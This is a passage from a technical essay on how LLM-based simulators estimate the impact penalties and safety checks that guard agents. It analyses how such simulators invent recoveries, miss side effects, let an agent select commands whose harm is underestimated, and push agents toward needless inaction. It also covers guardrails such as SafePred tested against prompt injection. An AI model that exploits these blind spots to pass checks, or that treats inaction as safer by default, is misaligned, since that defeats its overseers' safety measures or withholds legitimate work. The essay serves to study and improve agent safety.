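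*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models that predict the results of actions can lead to harm. It calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which action the agent selects. Three of the four mistakes in the table change which action the agent selects.

### Which way simulators err

The most direct evidence comes from the test in which Liu and colleagues gave the models the complete state. Almost all of the models' wrong predictions of the new state were for calls that changed something. The models tended to leave out changes, especially side effects of the main update. When they failed on calls that made three or more changes, they omitted newly added items in 68–79% of the cases where the tool added any. For calls that made five or more changes, many predictions listed none.

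In one case, a tool for returning equipment changed four fields and added a record to a log. Of the six models whose predictions Liu and colleagues describe, five left out the log record. GPT-5.4 included it and got all four fields right, but gave the record the wrong identifier.

This suggests that simulated penalties would be too low more often than too high, at least when the simulator knows the starting state. But the 68–79% figure is about additions, such as new log entries, and an impact penalty depends more on deletions. A simulator that has to guess the starting state could also invent files. This test probably wouldn't reveal that error because the simulator was given the starting state.

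Some of the inventions had the same effect as omissions. If the simulator invents a refusal, the command seems to change nothing, so its penalty is zero. In one case, a call marked a task as completed. The data in the prompt showed the task as still in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error saying that someone had already completed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the task did not exist. In another case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart, and the other three models labeled valid latitudes invalid.

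Simulators seem to return errors for valid calls fairly often. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a system that generates simulated tools for training agents, and it breaks down the simulator's mistakes by type, as graded by a language model. The simulator returned an error for a valid call in 58.3% of the mistakes. In another 31.5%, it correctly reported success or failure but got the rest of the reply wrong. It accepted a call that it should have rejected in only 10.0%. These shares depend on which calls the testers chose. The simulator was about equally accurate on valid calls (82.5%) and on calls that broke a documented rule (83.6%), so a test with more rule-breaking calls would probably have found more that were wrongly accepted.

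*SynthTools* calls this pattern favorable, because a false rejection leads to another attempt, while a false acceptance could slip into the training data. For an impact penalty, what matters is where in the simulation the mistake happens:

| Mistake | On the candidate action | On a later attempt to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a failure | Penalty too low, because nothing seems to change | Penalty too high, because recovery seems impossible |
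| Inventing a success | Penalty too high, because the command seems to do damage that it can't do | Penalty too low, because the loss seems reversible |

If the language model wrongly predicted that the candidate command would fail, the command would have no penalty and keep its full task score, because in the procedure described earlier the agent sets the task scores before it simulates anything. The error would do little harm if it also lowered the task score, since the agent would then have no reason to run the command.

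Simulators also predict success for actions that fail. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a household game in which the agent tries to take a second soap bottle out of a garbage can. The simulator retrieved records of similar actions that had worked and predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but in the real game nothing happens. A simulator could easily make the same mistake with `git restore notes.txt`. This command brings back files that Git has saved, and most recorded uses of it probably succeed, but here it would fail because Git never saved `notes.txt`.

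Researchers have measured omissions, invented refusals and invented successes, but only in predictions of what a tool returns or changes. The formula implies whether each error would raise or lower a penalty, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. No one seems to have measured how often simulators invent backups or other ways to recover, although that error alone can make an agent choose a destructive command.

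### Side effects the model cannot describe

A model may also miss a side effect because it has no way to describe it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discuss this for symbolic planners, which search for a sequence of actions using a model that lists which facts each action makes true or false. People have often written the model and the goal together by hand, and may have included only the effects that mattered for that goal. Klassen and colleagues count an unrequested change as a side effect whether or not it appears in the model, so a plan can have side effects that its model doesn't predict.

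In one example, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The model records whether each square of the map has oil on it, so a planner can detect the problem and have the truck clean up a few squares. If the model left out the oil, driving straight to the factory would appear to have no side effects.

Klassen and colleagues distinguish a model that cannot describe an effect from one that can describe it but wrongly shows it as impossible. This matters for simulated penalties too, because a language model can name almost anything, but the agent may have it fill in a fixed checklist. If the checklist has no entry for `notes.txt`, and no goal mentions the notes, deleting them makes no difference to either branch. The estimated loss is then exactly zero, however many times the simulator runs. If the entry exists and the simulator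 wrongly marks the notes as safe, running it again might at least give a different answer.

A missing entry can also make the penalty too high, as in the earlier example where the checklist left out the stashed copy of the notes.

Klassen and colleagues do not test their argument, so their paper explains how such gaps arise but not how often. They also note that learned models may have much larger vocabularies than hand-written ones, which could help a planner detect side effects that its users never thought of.

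### One false way back

When the penalty is based on reachability, a small prediction error can make it far too low if the error invents a way to recover. Krakovna and colleagues define reachability as a maximum over policies, so one working route is enough to make a state reachable. Each command is a one-way link from one possible state to another. After `git clean -fd` deletes the only copy of the notes, no link leads back to any state that contains them.

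Suppose the simulator predicts that `git restore notes.txt` would bring the file back. This adds one false link from the state without the notes to the original state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the original state rises from 0 to 0.99, and the loss for that state falls from 1 to 0.01.

The same link affects every other state that contains the notes. A state $k$ steps from the original one has a reachability of $0.99^k$ if the agent does nothing. After the deletion its reachability should be 0, but the false link makes it $0.99^{k+1}$, because the agent seems to need only one extra step. A single wrong prediction therefore reduces the estimated loss to one hundredth of the true loss for every such state, even if there are a thousand of them, and to zero if there is no discounting.

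Missing a real link often affects the penalty much less than inventing one, because the agent may have another route of similar length. The maximum therefore makes invented routes more dangerous than missed ones, and it means that a thorough search for ways to recover can make the penalty less accurate. If the simulator wrongly reports success for 5% of recovery attempts that would fail, and its mistakes are independent, then an agent that simulates 20 such attempts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

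Some false links have little effect on the penalty, though. *MEND* (2026) studies models that predict compressed numerical descriptions of an environment instead of text. It distinguishes between predicted states that are unreachable from the current state and those that are reachable, but not with the action taken. If no copy of the notes exists, the agent can't get them back, and predicting that it can makes the penalty much too low. If the notes are in the stash, a simulator might wrongly predict that `git restore` brings them back, when the right command is `git stash pop`. This error barely changes the penalty, because the notes really are one step away.

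A command meant to undo an action may restore most of the earlier state but not all of it. *Can You Undo It?* tested this on real tools. One test involved a Git commit, which saves a version of the project, made while a merge of two lines of work was pending. The documented way to undo a commit, a soft reset, did not restore all the information about the pending merge. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it did before, but it also erased a row that someone else had since added to the table. Restoring a saved copy of a text file wiped out edits another person had made in the meantime. A simulator that treats such commands as a perfect undo makes the penalty too low, and the error is serious if the lost work is someone else's.

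Even if a link is correct, the agent may not recover what it lost. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate computers can restore earlier states. The strongest agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited success, and agents rarely attempted recovery unless told to. These models are no longer the latest, but both penalties assume the best possible policy, so a correctly calculated penalty can still be lower than the loss people suffer.

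### Random errors blur the difference between safe and harmful

Even if a simulator's errors were not biased in either direction, they would still make AUP's penalty too high on average, just as chance differences between small numbers of simulated attempts do.

Suppose both estimates for a goal have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the command has no real effect on the goal. Any gap between the estimates then comes from these errors. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for the expected value of the highest of $n$ draws. For two draws, the higher one is on average $0.564\sigma$ above the mean and the lower one is equally far below it, so the expected gap is $1.128\sigma$. A penalty on changes in either direction therefore averages $1.128\sigma$ even though the command has no effect on the goal. A penalty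 on decreases alone averages $0.564\sigma$, because the gap looks like a loss only half the time.

With a true loss of $\delta$, the average excess in AUP's penalty is

$$2\left[\tau\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right) - \delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right)\right], \qquad \tau = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of a given point. For a penalty on decreases alone, the excess is half as large.

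| True loss | Average excess with absolute differences | Average excess with decreases only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.128\sigma$ | $0.564\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | $0.399\sigma$ | $0.200\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | $0.101\sigma$ | $0.050\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | $0.017\sigma$ | $0.009\sigma$ |

The excess shrinks when losses are large because prediction errors rarely make a large loss look like a gain. Overestimates and underestimates then balance out as they would without the absolute value.

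Noise therefore raises the penalties of harmless commands most. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1. A command that harms nothing gets an average penalty of 0.113, while one whose true harm to every goal is 0.3 gets 0.302. The gap between them falls from 0.3 to 0.189. Averaging over more goals makes the penalty steadier but doesn't restore the gap, because noise inflates each goal's term. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because it multiplies the false part of the penalty as well as the true part.

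Doing nothing is the only option that noise doesn't affect, because it is compared with itself and so its penalty is always zero. Noise therefore pushes the agent towards inaction, even when every available command is safe.

The two branches often share some of their noise, which reduces the excess penalty. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the excess for a harmless command is $1.128\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can penalize either absolute differences or only decreases, whether the measure is reachability or attainable utility. Counting only decreases would halve the excess, but the penalty would no longer discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch.

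These figures assume normally distributed errors, but nobody seems to have measured how the errors in simulated penalties are distributed. Errors about files may well be all or nothing, because a simulator either predicts a deletion or misses it. The figures would then change, but random errors would still make harmless commands look worse than they are.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

An agent compares several candidate actions and tends to choose one with a low estimated penalty. If the estimates contain errors, it will favor actions whose harm the simulator has underestimated.

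Suppose the candidates have equal task scores and equal true penalties, and each estimated penalty has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. ($\sigma$ now refers to the whole penalty, not to the estimate for a single goal.) The agent picks the lowest estimate, and the expected amount by which this is too low depends on the number of candidates:

| Equally harmful candidates | How much too low the chosen estimate is, on average |
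|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.564\sigma$ |
| 3 | $0.846\sigma$ |
| 5 | $1.163\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.539\sigma$ |

Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate favors those whose penalties were underestimated. If every candidate has a true penalty of 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.15, the lowest of five estimates averages about 0.33, and the lowest of ten about 0.27. Considering more candidates therefore lowers the chosen candidate's estimated penalty, while its true penalty stays at 0.5.

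A fixed safety limit has the same weakness. If the agent may run any command with an estimated penalty below 0.3, a candidate command with a true penalty of 0.5 gets past the limit 9% of the time. With five such candidates, the chance that at least one gets past is 38%, and with ten it is 62%.

The decision researchers Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their simplest example, quoted in the article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

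The curse weakens when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after finding an error in their original simulation. When each of three options is better than the next by one standard deviation of the estimates, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.21 and the best option is picked 92% of the time. The original paper had given the disappointment as 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades much more slowly than it first seemed. It therefore matters most for an agent when all the candidates are about equally harmful, and less when one is clearly safer, like the stash.

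The calculation also assumes that errors differ between candidates. If the simulator makes the same mistake about all of them, choosing among them adds no further bias, although all the penalties are still wrong.

This problem can occur without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which someone uses a model fitted to past data to choose the best level of a treatment. The model is accurate and calibrated on that data, but it has the wrong form, and the level it recommends has no benefit. Its predictions are less accurate at that level than on average. A simulator could fail in the same way if it predicts ordinary commands well but an unusual one badly. A search for high-scoring commands may then pick the unusual one because the simulator doesn't predict its harm.

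The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the same tendency in planning systems, which favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. It also covers attacks in which people craft inputs to mislead a simulator.

### Rare disasters

Some commands are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. Suppose a command has a 2% chance of destroying everything in a folder. A simulator that gives only the most likely outcome will always predict that nothing goes wrong, even if it assigns some probability to the loss.

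Even with ten independent samples, the agent will usually miss the disaster. The chance that all ten miss it is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, and the estimated risk is then zero. In another 17% of cases, the disaster appears exactly once, and the estimated risk is 10%, which is five times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually too low, and ten samples can never give exactly 2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once, the agent would need 149 samples.

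Choosing between candidates makes this worse. If the agent has five commands that each carry a 2% risk of disaster and takes ten samples of each, at least one command will almost certainly show no disaster. That command appears to have no penalty, so the agent will probably run it.

Even a perfect estimate would not necessarily stop the agent. If a command has a 2% chance of a disaster that would reduce every goal from 1 to 0, the average loss is 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent will choose that command over a safe one even if its task score is only slightly higher. An agent that runs 50 such commands has a 64% chance of causing at least one disaster. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a limit on average harm can allow a small number of severe accidents.

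These calculations assume that the simulator gives the disaster its true probability. In the incident with the 48,000 deleted files, a simulator might have sampled a hundred different results, all based on the assumption that the folders were ordinary folders and not junctions. None of those results would have included the damage.

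## What happens to the estimate when the simulation runs many steps ahead?

Predicting what a command does takes one step, but predicting whether anyone can repair the result can take many, because a repair is a sequence of later actions that all have to work. Suppose a command deletes a database table, and last night's backup contains a copy. To restore the table, an agent has to find the backup, copy it to the right machine, find the decryption key, decrypt the backup, extract the table, load it and restart the service. If all seven steps would work, a state with the table has a reachability of $0.99^7$, or about 0.93, so the loss is only 0.07, but if the key is missing, the loss is 1.

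Attainable utility depends on the same seven steps, so the agent needs a rollout for either penalty. One wrong prediction in a rollout can lead to others. If the simulator invents a key at step three, it will probably predict at step four that the key works.

These errors have more chances to accumulate in the branch where the agent deletes the table. If the agent does nothing, the table is still there and a goal that needs it may be one step away. After the deletion, the same goal is at least eight steps away. Subtracting one branch's estimate from the other therefore won't cancel most of the errors.

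### Ten steps at 95%

If a simulator gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets ten steps in a row right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For 20 steps it is 36%, and for 50 steps it is 8%.

This calculation treats every mistake as fatal, but many are harmless. A wrong file size or timestamp in the simulated backup folder doesn't affect whether the agent can restore the table. If only one mistake in five concerns something the repair depends on, the relevant error rate is 1% per step, and a ten-step simulation has a 90% chance of containing no such mistake.

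The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is also doubtful. *The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls it a useful null model but not a confirmed law. The survey finds that long runs tend either to go fine or to fail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measures how mistakes accumulate in 255 scenarios built on six small Python services, including a bank ledger, a file system and a rate limiter (a program that rejects users who make too many requests). The model sees the service's code and a record of earlier calls. Zhang then makes one small change to the code or to a stored value, and the model predicts the replies to 40 further calls. The benchmark also runs those calls without the change, so, like an impact penalty, it has one branch with the intervention and one without.

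In one scenario, the change makes the rate limiter reject requests of size 1. Three later calls get a different reply because their size is 1. Three more get a different reply only because the earlier rejections left the counters lower than they would have been, so a model has to keep track of those rejections to predict the replies.

On the replies that a change affected, four models scored 54–62% when they were given the correct replies to earlier calls. When given their own earlier predictions instead, they scored 25–33%, hardly better than the 23–29% they scored with no earlier replies to the 40 calls. The first mistake in a rollout typically came at the second or third call. After ten calls, at most 9.8% of any model's rollouts were free of mistakes.

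That 9.8% is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got the first reply right in 73.7% of scenarios. If every call had the same independent chance of being right, only 4.7% of its rollouts would have survived ten calls, and practically none would have survived 40. Three of the 255 survived 40, probably because some scenarios are much easier than others, so mistakes cluster in the hard ones.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for current simulators. The four models are no longer the latest, and three of them answered without reasoning first. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's score on affected replies from 62% to 81% when it could see the correct earlier replies, but only from 25% to 35% when it could see none. So reasoning helped more with predicting the next reply than with keeping track of a hidden state. The test also requires an exact match, and for 69–88% of calls in the rollouts, the models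 still correctly predicted whether the call would succeed.

Some of the errors would leave damage unpenalized. Even when the models were shown the correct earlier replies, 34% of DeepSeek's wrong predictions on affected replies, and 28% of Kimi K2.5's, were exactly what the unchanged service would have returned. In those cases the two simulated branches would have been identical. But when Zhang made changes that affected no replies, the same two models still got 21–25% of replies wrong, and a penalty would count those errors as real effects.

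### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard bound on how wrong an estimate can get in the worst case. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to show how accurately an agent has to know its environment before it can plan well. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately. The version below is simpler and more common.

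Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward $r(s)$ between 0 and 1 at every step, for example 1 whenever the table exists. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward that some policy collects from state $s$ on the real machine, and $\hat V(s)$ the total it collects in the simulator. Neither can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the real probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under that policy, and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ the simulated one. Assume that the simulator computes rewards correctly and that the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*, meaning that in any state, the simulator puts at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states.

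Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

The first sum is the error from this step. It moves at most $\varepsilon$ of the probability between states whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the error from all later steps. If $D$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state, this sum contributes at most $\gamma D$. Therefore

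$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single mistake can change every later reward, and the other because the simulator can make a mistake at every step. The bound holds for every policy, including the best one, so it also applies to attainable utility, which is the value of the best policy.

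Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the proof overcounts. It adds a fresh error of $\varepsilon$ at each step, even for the share of probability that has already gone astray, and over a long horizon the total can exceed 100%. They track what the real and simulated futures still have in common, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ of the probability after $t$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and ten steps, that is the same 60% as before. Their bound is

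$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Discount factor | Error per step | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to looking roughly 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 to roughly 100. In the second row the simulator is five times as accurate, but the standard bound allows the estimate to be almost completely wrong.

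Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound exactly, so no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. In terms of the example, the table stays forever, but at every step the simulator gives it a probability $\varepsilon$ of vanishing for good. The worst error is a false prediction of irreversible loss, which is what an impact penalty tries to detect.

A penalty compares two values, so the error in their difference can be twice as large as the error in either one. With the numbers in the first row, suppose the agent would collect the full 10 if it did nothing and 0 after the deletion. The simulator could estimate these values as 6.9 and 3.1, which would reduce the estimated loss from 10 to 3.8.

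The procedure described earlier estimates the chance of achieving a goal within $H$ steps rather than a sum of rewards, but similar reasoning applies. For any fixed policy, the simulated chance can differ from the real one by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$. When $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $H$ is ten, this limit is about 40 percentage points.

A developer can't tell from bounds this loose whether a penalty is right, because they assume that every mistake distorts the estimate as much as possible and in the same direction. In an exact form of the lemma, the gap between the simulated and real values equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average amount by which a step's mistake shifts the predicted future value, taken over the states the agent would really visit. A mistake about a timestamp leaves that value unchanged, so it adds nothing to the gap, and mistakes that raise the value can offset mistakes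 that lower it.

The lemma requires an $\varepsilon$ that holds in every state, but a benchmark gives only an average over the states it includes. A simulator that is 95% accurate on ordinary sessions may be far less accurate on a machine that has just lost its database.

### Do simulated plans work in reality?

A more direct test replays simulated actions in the real environment, as in the ALFWorld and SciWorld tests described earlier. Li and colleagues did this with the small models they fine-tuned on text games and a simulated online shop. Seven agents, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each task once in the real environment and once in the simulator. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of the replays divided by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means planning in the simulator worked as well overall as acting in the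 real environment.

These are the averages over the seven agents for the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Environment | Success in reality | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

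A simulator's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how its rollouts will turn out. In TextWorld, the simulator's replies matched the real ones exactly only 70.6% of the time, and simple multiplication gives about a 3% chance that ten replies in a row all match. Yet the replays succeeded 92% as often as the agents did in reality. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, and others evidently didn't matter for the task. WebShop had a higher one-step accuracy, 79%, but a lower ratio of replay success to real success.

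The main problem in WebShop was the search results, which are too varied for a simulator to guess. When the rollout began with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%, so much of what looked like accumulating error came from not having those results at the start. Li and colleagues report this for only one of the seven agents, but the effect is large and fits the earlier finding that a simulator can't predict files it has never seen.

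These ratios may not fully carry over to impact penalties, because they come from simulators trained on tens of thousands of sessions in the same environment. With ordinary prompted simulators, Long and colleagues measured ratios of 0.03 in ALFWorld and 0.53 in SciWorld. Most agents work on computers for which nobody has trained a simulator, so a developer may at first get results closer to these lower figures.

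The ratio also leaves out the success rate inside the simulator, which a penalty would use. On average, that rate was within about 3 points of the real rate in the three games and 8 points too low in the shop. The errors for individual agents were larger and went in both directions. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 66% of tasks in reality but 46% in the simulator. On replay, 58% of its simulated attempts worked, so the simulator had counted some working plans as failures. In TextWorld, GPT-4o mini succeeded every time in the simulator, but only 69% of its attempts worked on replay.

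GPT-4o mini had low ratios elsewhere too, down to 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute this to weaker agents doing things that rarely occur in the training sessions, which came from GPT-4o. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, training the simulator on sessions from four different agents raised GPT-4o mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Attempts to recover from a disaster could easily have the same problem, because ordinary logs contain few of them. The branch in which the agent does nothing would look much more like the training data, so the simulator would probably be more accurate there than in the branch with the damage.

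Finally, a replay counts as a success if the agent completes the task, so a simulator could leave out a side effect, such as a broken vase, without lowering its score.

### Risks several steps away

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a predictor could foresee safety violations in recorded sessions from two safety benchmarks, HarnessAudit (digital office work) and IS-Bench (household tasks). The predictor received the history up to some point and the agent's next action, and had to judge whether a particular step would break a safety rule. Counting that next action as the first step, the predictor judged steps up to the sixth in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench.

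In one illustration, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing people's personal details, and acknowledges that the operation is complete. Only the third step breaks a rule. A predictor given the first step and asked about the third should give a warning.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen-AgentWorld. *Recall*, the share of risky steps that a predictor flagged, often fell sharply after the first step, while overall accuracy stayed high. Most steps are safe, so a predictor can miss many of the risky ones and still be accurate overall. The predictors also got worse at naming the rule that a step would break.

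The decline didn't occur in every case. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed fairly stable when it judged the later step directly, and some curves for the household tasks rose again at the third step. Simulating the steps in between didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks with the full safety rules, it gave higher accuracy but lower recall at the sixth step than judging that step directly.

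The test is harder than a penalty calculation in one respect, because the predictor has to guess the agent's later actions as well as their effects. An agent computing a penalty chooses the simulated actions itself, but here the correct answers come from what the agent did in the recorded session. If the predictor expects the agent to publish at the fourth step and the agent publishes at the third, it gets both steps wrong. The drop in recall therefore doesn't measure simulation error alone, but it does show that a predictor can have good accuracy several steps ahead and still miss most of the harm.

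### How far ahead should an agent look?

A short horizon avoids accumulated errors but can misjudge the impact of an action by leaving out later steps. If the agent simulates only five steps after deleting the table, it can't complete the seven-step repair, so a recoverable loss looks permanent. If the goal takes more than five steps even when the agent does nothing, it looks unattainable in both branches, and the deletion appears to have no impact. With a horizon of seven and a 5% chance of a relevant mistake at each step, the simulated repair is free of such mistakes about 70% of the time. This is unreliable, but still better than a horizon of five, which always gets this case wrong.

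A longer horizon also gives a planner more opportunities to find steps that undo an action's effects in the simulation but wouldn't in reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models (2026)* describes this as a problem of decision-making as well as prediction, since a planner may assign a high value to plans that would never succeed outside the simulation.

Research on other kinds of planning supports a compromise between short and long simulations. *POMRL (2022)* builds on a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that the best horizon, or number of steps to plan ahead, gets longer as the model becomes more accurate. *HaM-World (2026)*, which concerns physical control tasks and not language models, found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, results on three of the four were 9–86% worse than at its usual horizon of six.

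Those planners need to look only a few steps ahead because they observe the real environment after every action and plan again. This helps an impact penalty less. Observing the machine after each command corrects the simulated state, but if the first command destroyed the only copy of a table, the correction comes too late to prevent the loss.

No single number of steps will suit every goal. Restoring a file from Git may take one command and restoring a database seven, so the horizon for each goal should cover at least the shortest plausible repair and be the same in both branches. The results from WebShop suggest that the agent should take its first step on the real machine where it can, for example by checking that the backup and its key exist before it simulates a restoration. Developers should measure a simulator's recall of real losses at each horizon, as well as its overall accuracy,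 to find out how many steps ahead they can trust it.

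## Has simulating actions first made agents safer in tests?

Several systems that simulate actions first have scored better on safety tests. Those tests mostly used a simulator to predict whether an action would break a rule or make the task fail, and they didn't measure impact. An impact penalty grows with the possibilities an action removes, even if no rule protects them. In the repository example, `git clean -fd` tidies the folder but permanently deletes `notes.txt`. The task succeeds, and if no rule mentions the notes, a check for broken rules would miss the loss. An agent that looks up a customer's address without permission breaks a rule but changes almost nothing, so its penalty would be close to zero.

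The results are therefore only indirect evidence about impact penalties, but they do show whether agents get any safety benefit from looking ahead.

### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues ran the simplest of these tests in WebShop, the simulated online shop. A purchase ends the attempt, so an agent that buys the wrong item can't correct its mistake. Before buying, the agent simulated the purchase, and it went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed, depending on how many checks it could make:

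| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

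Every agent did at least slightly better with checks, though gains of a point or two could be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo nearly doubled its success rate with two checks. The two strongest agents gained at most four points.

More checks often made results worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to each check adding to the agent's history and changing what it does next, which can make the simulator's predictions less reliable. Repeated checks might also hurt by giving a bad purchase more chances to pass, just as a fixed penalty limit lets more harmful commands through when an agent considers more candidates. GPT-4o kept improving up to 50 checks, so these effects don't outweigh the benefits of checking for every agent.

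This experiment shows that a simulator can improve decisions about an action that the agent can't undo. But the simulator is only used to check whether the action will complete the task. If the task were to tidy a folder, `git clean -fd` would pass the same check, even though it deletes untracked files that git can't restore.

### SafePred

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's actions and blocks or corrects some of them. They wanted to catch actions that look reasonable now and cause trouble later. In their example, an agent changes the computer's main Python version to get a project running, which breaks system services that depend on the old version. SafePred works as follows:

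1. Before the task, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules. The list also includes a general rule that actions must serve the task.
2. The agent proposes an action. The simulator receives it with a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps.
3. The simulator predicts how the screen will change. It also describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it will create an obstacle that the agent can't remove.
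4. The simulator names any rules that the action would break, and these determine a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the agent acts. If not, the simulator explains the problem and suggests alternatives, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The simulator doesn't use a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of predictions unreliable. SafePred comes closest to measuring impact in the simulator's prompt, which includes a question about whether the action could cause irreversible changes such as file deletion or data loss. But the risk score depends on broken rules, so an irreversible deletion doesn't raise it unless a rule covers the deletion.

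Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave on its own or encounter a *prompt injection*, planted text meant to give it new instructions. WASP tests agents against prompt injections on websites. The agent was GPT-4o and the simulator was Qwen3-Max, both now out of date. HarmonyGuard, one of the alternatives, checks actions against rules and gives feedback but doesn't predict consequences.

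| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best result on every measure, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without it, so SafePred was probably not safe only because it blocked work. It beat HarmonyGuard by 21 points in task completion on WASP, but by about 5 points in following the rules.

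It is less clear how much of this advantage came from predicting outcomes. When Chen and colleagues had several guardrails label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. A third system, which only classifies text, scored 89.4% and raised fewer false alarms. SafePred's larger advantage in complete tasks may therefore come more from its advice and replanning than from better prediction.

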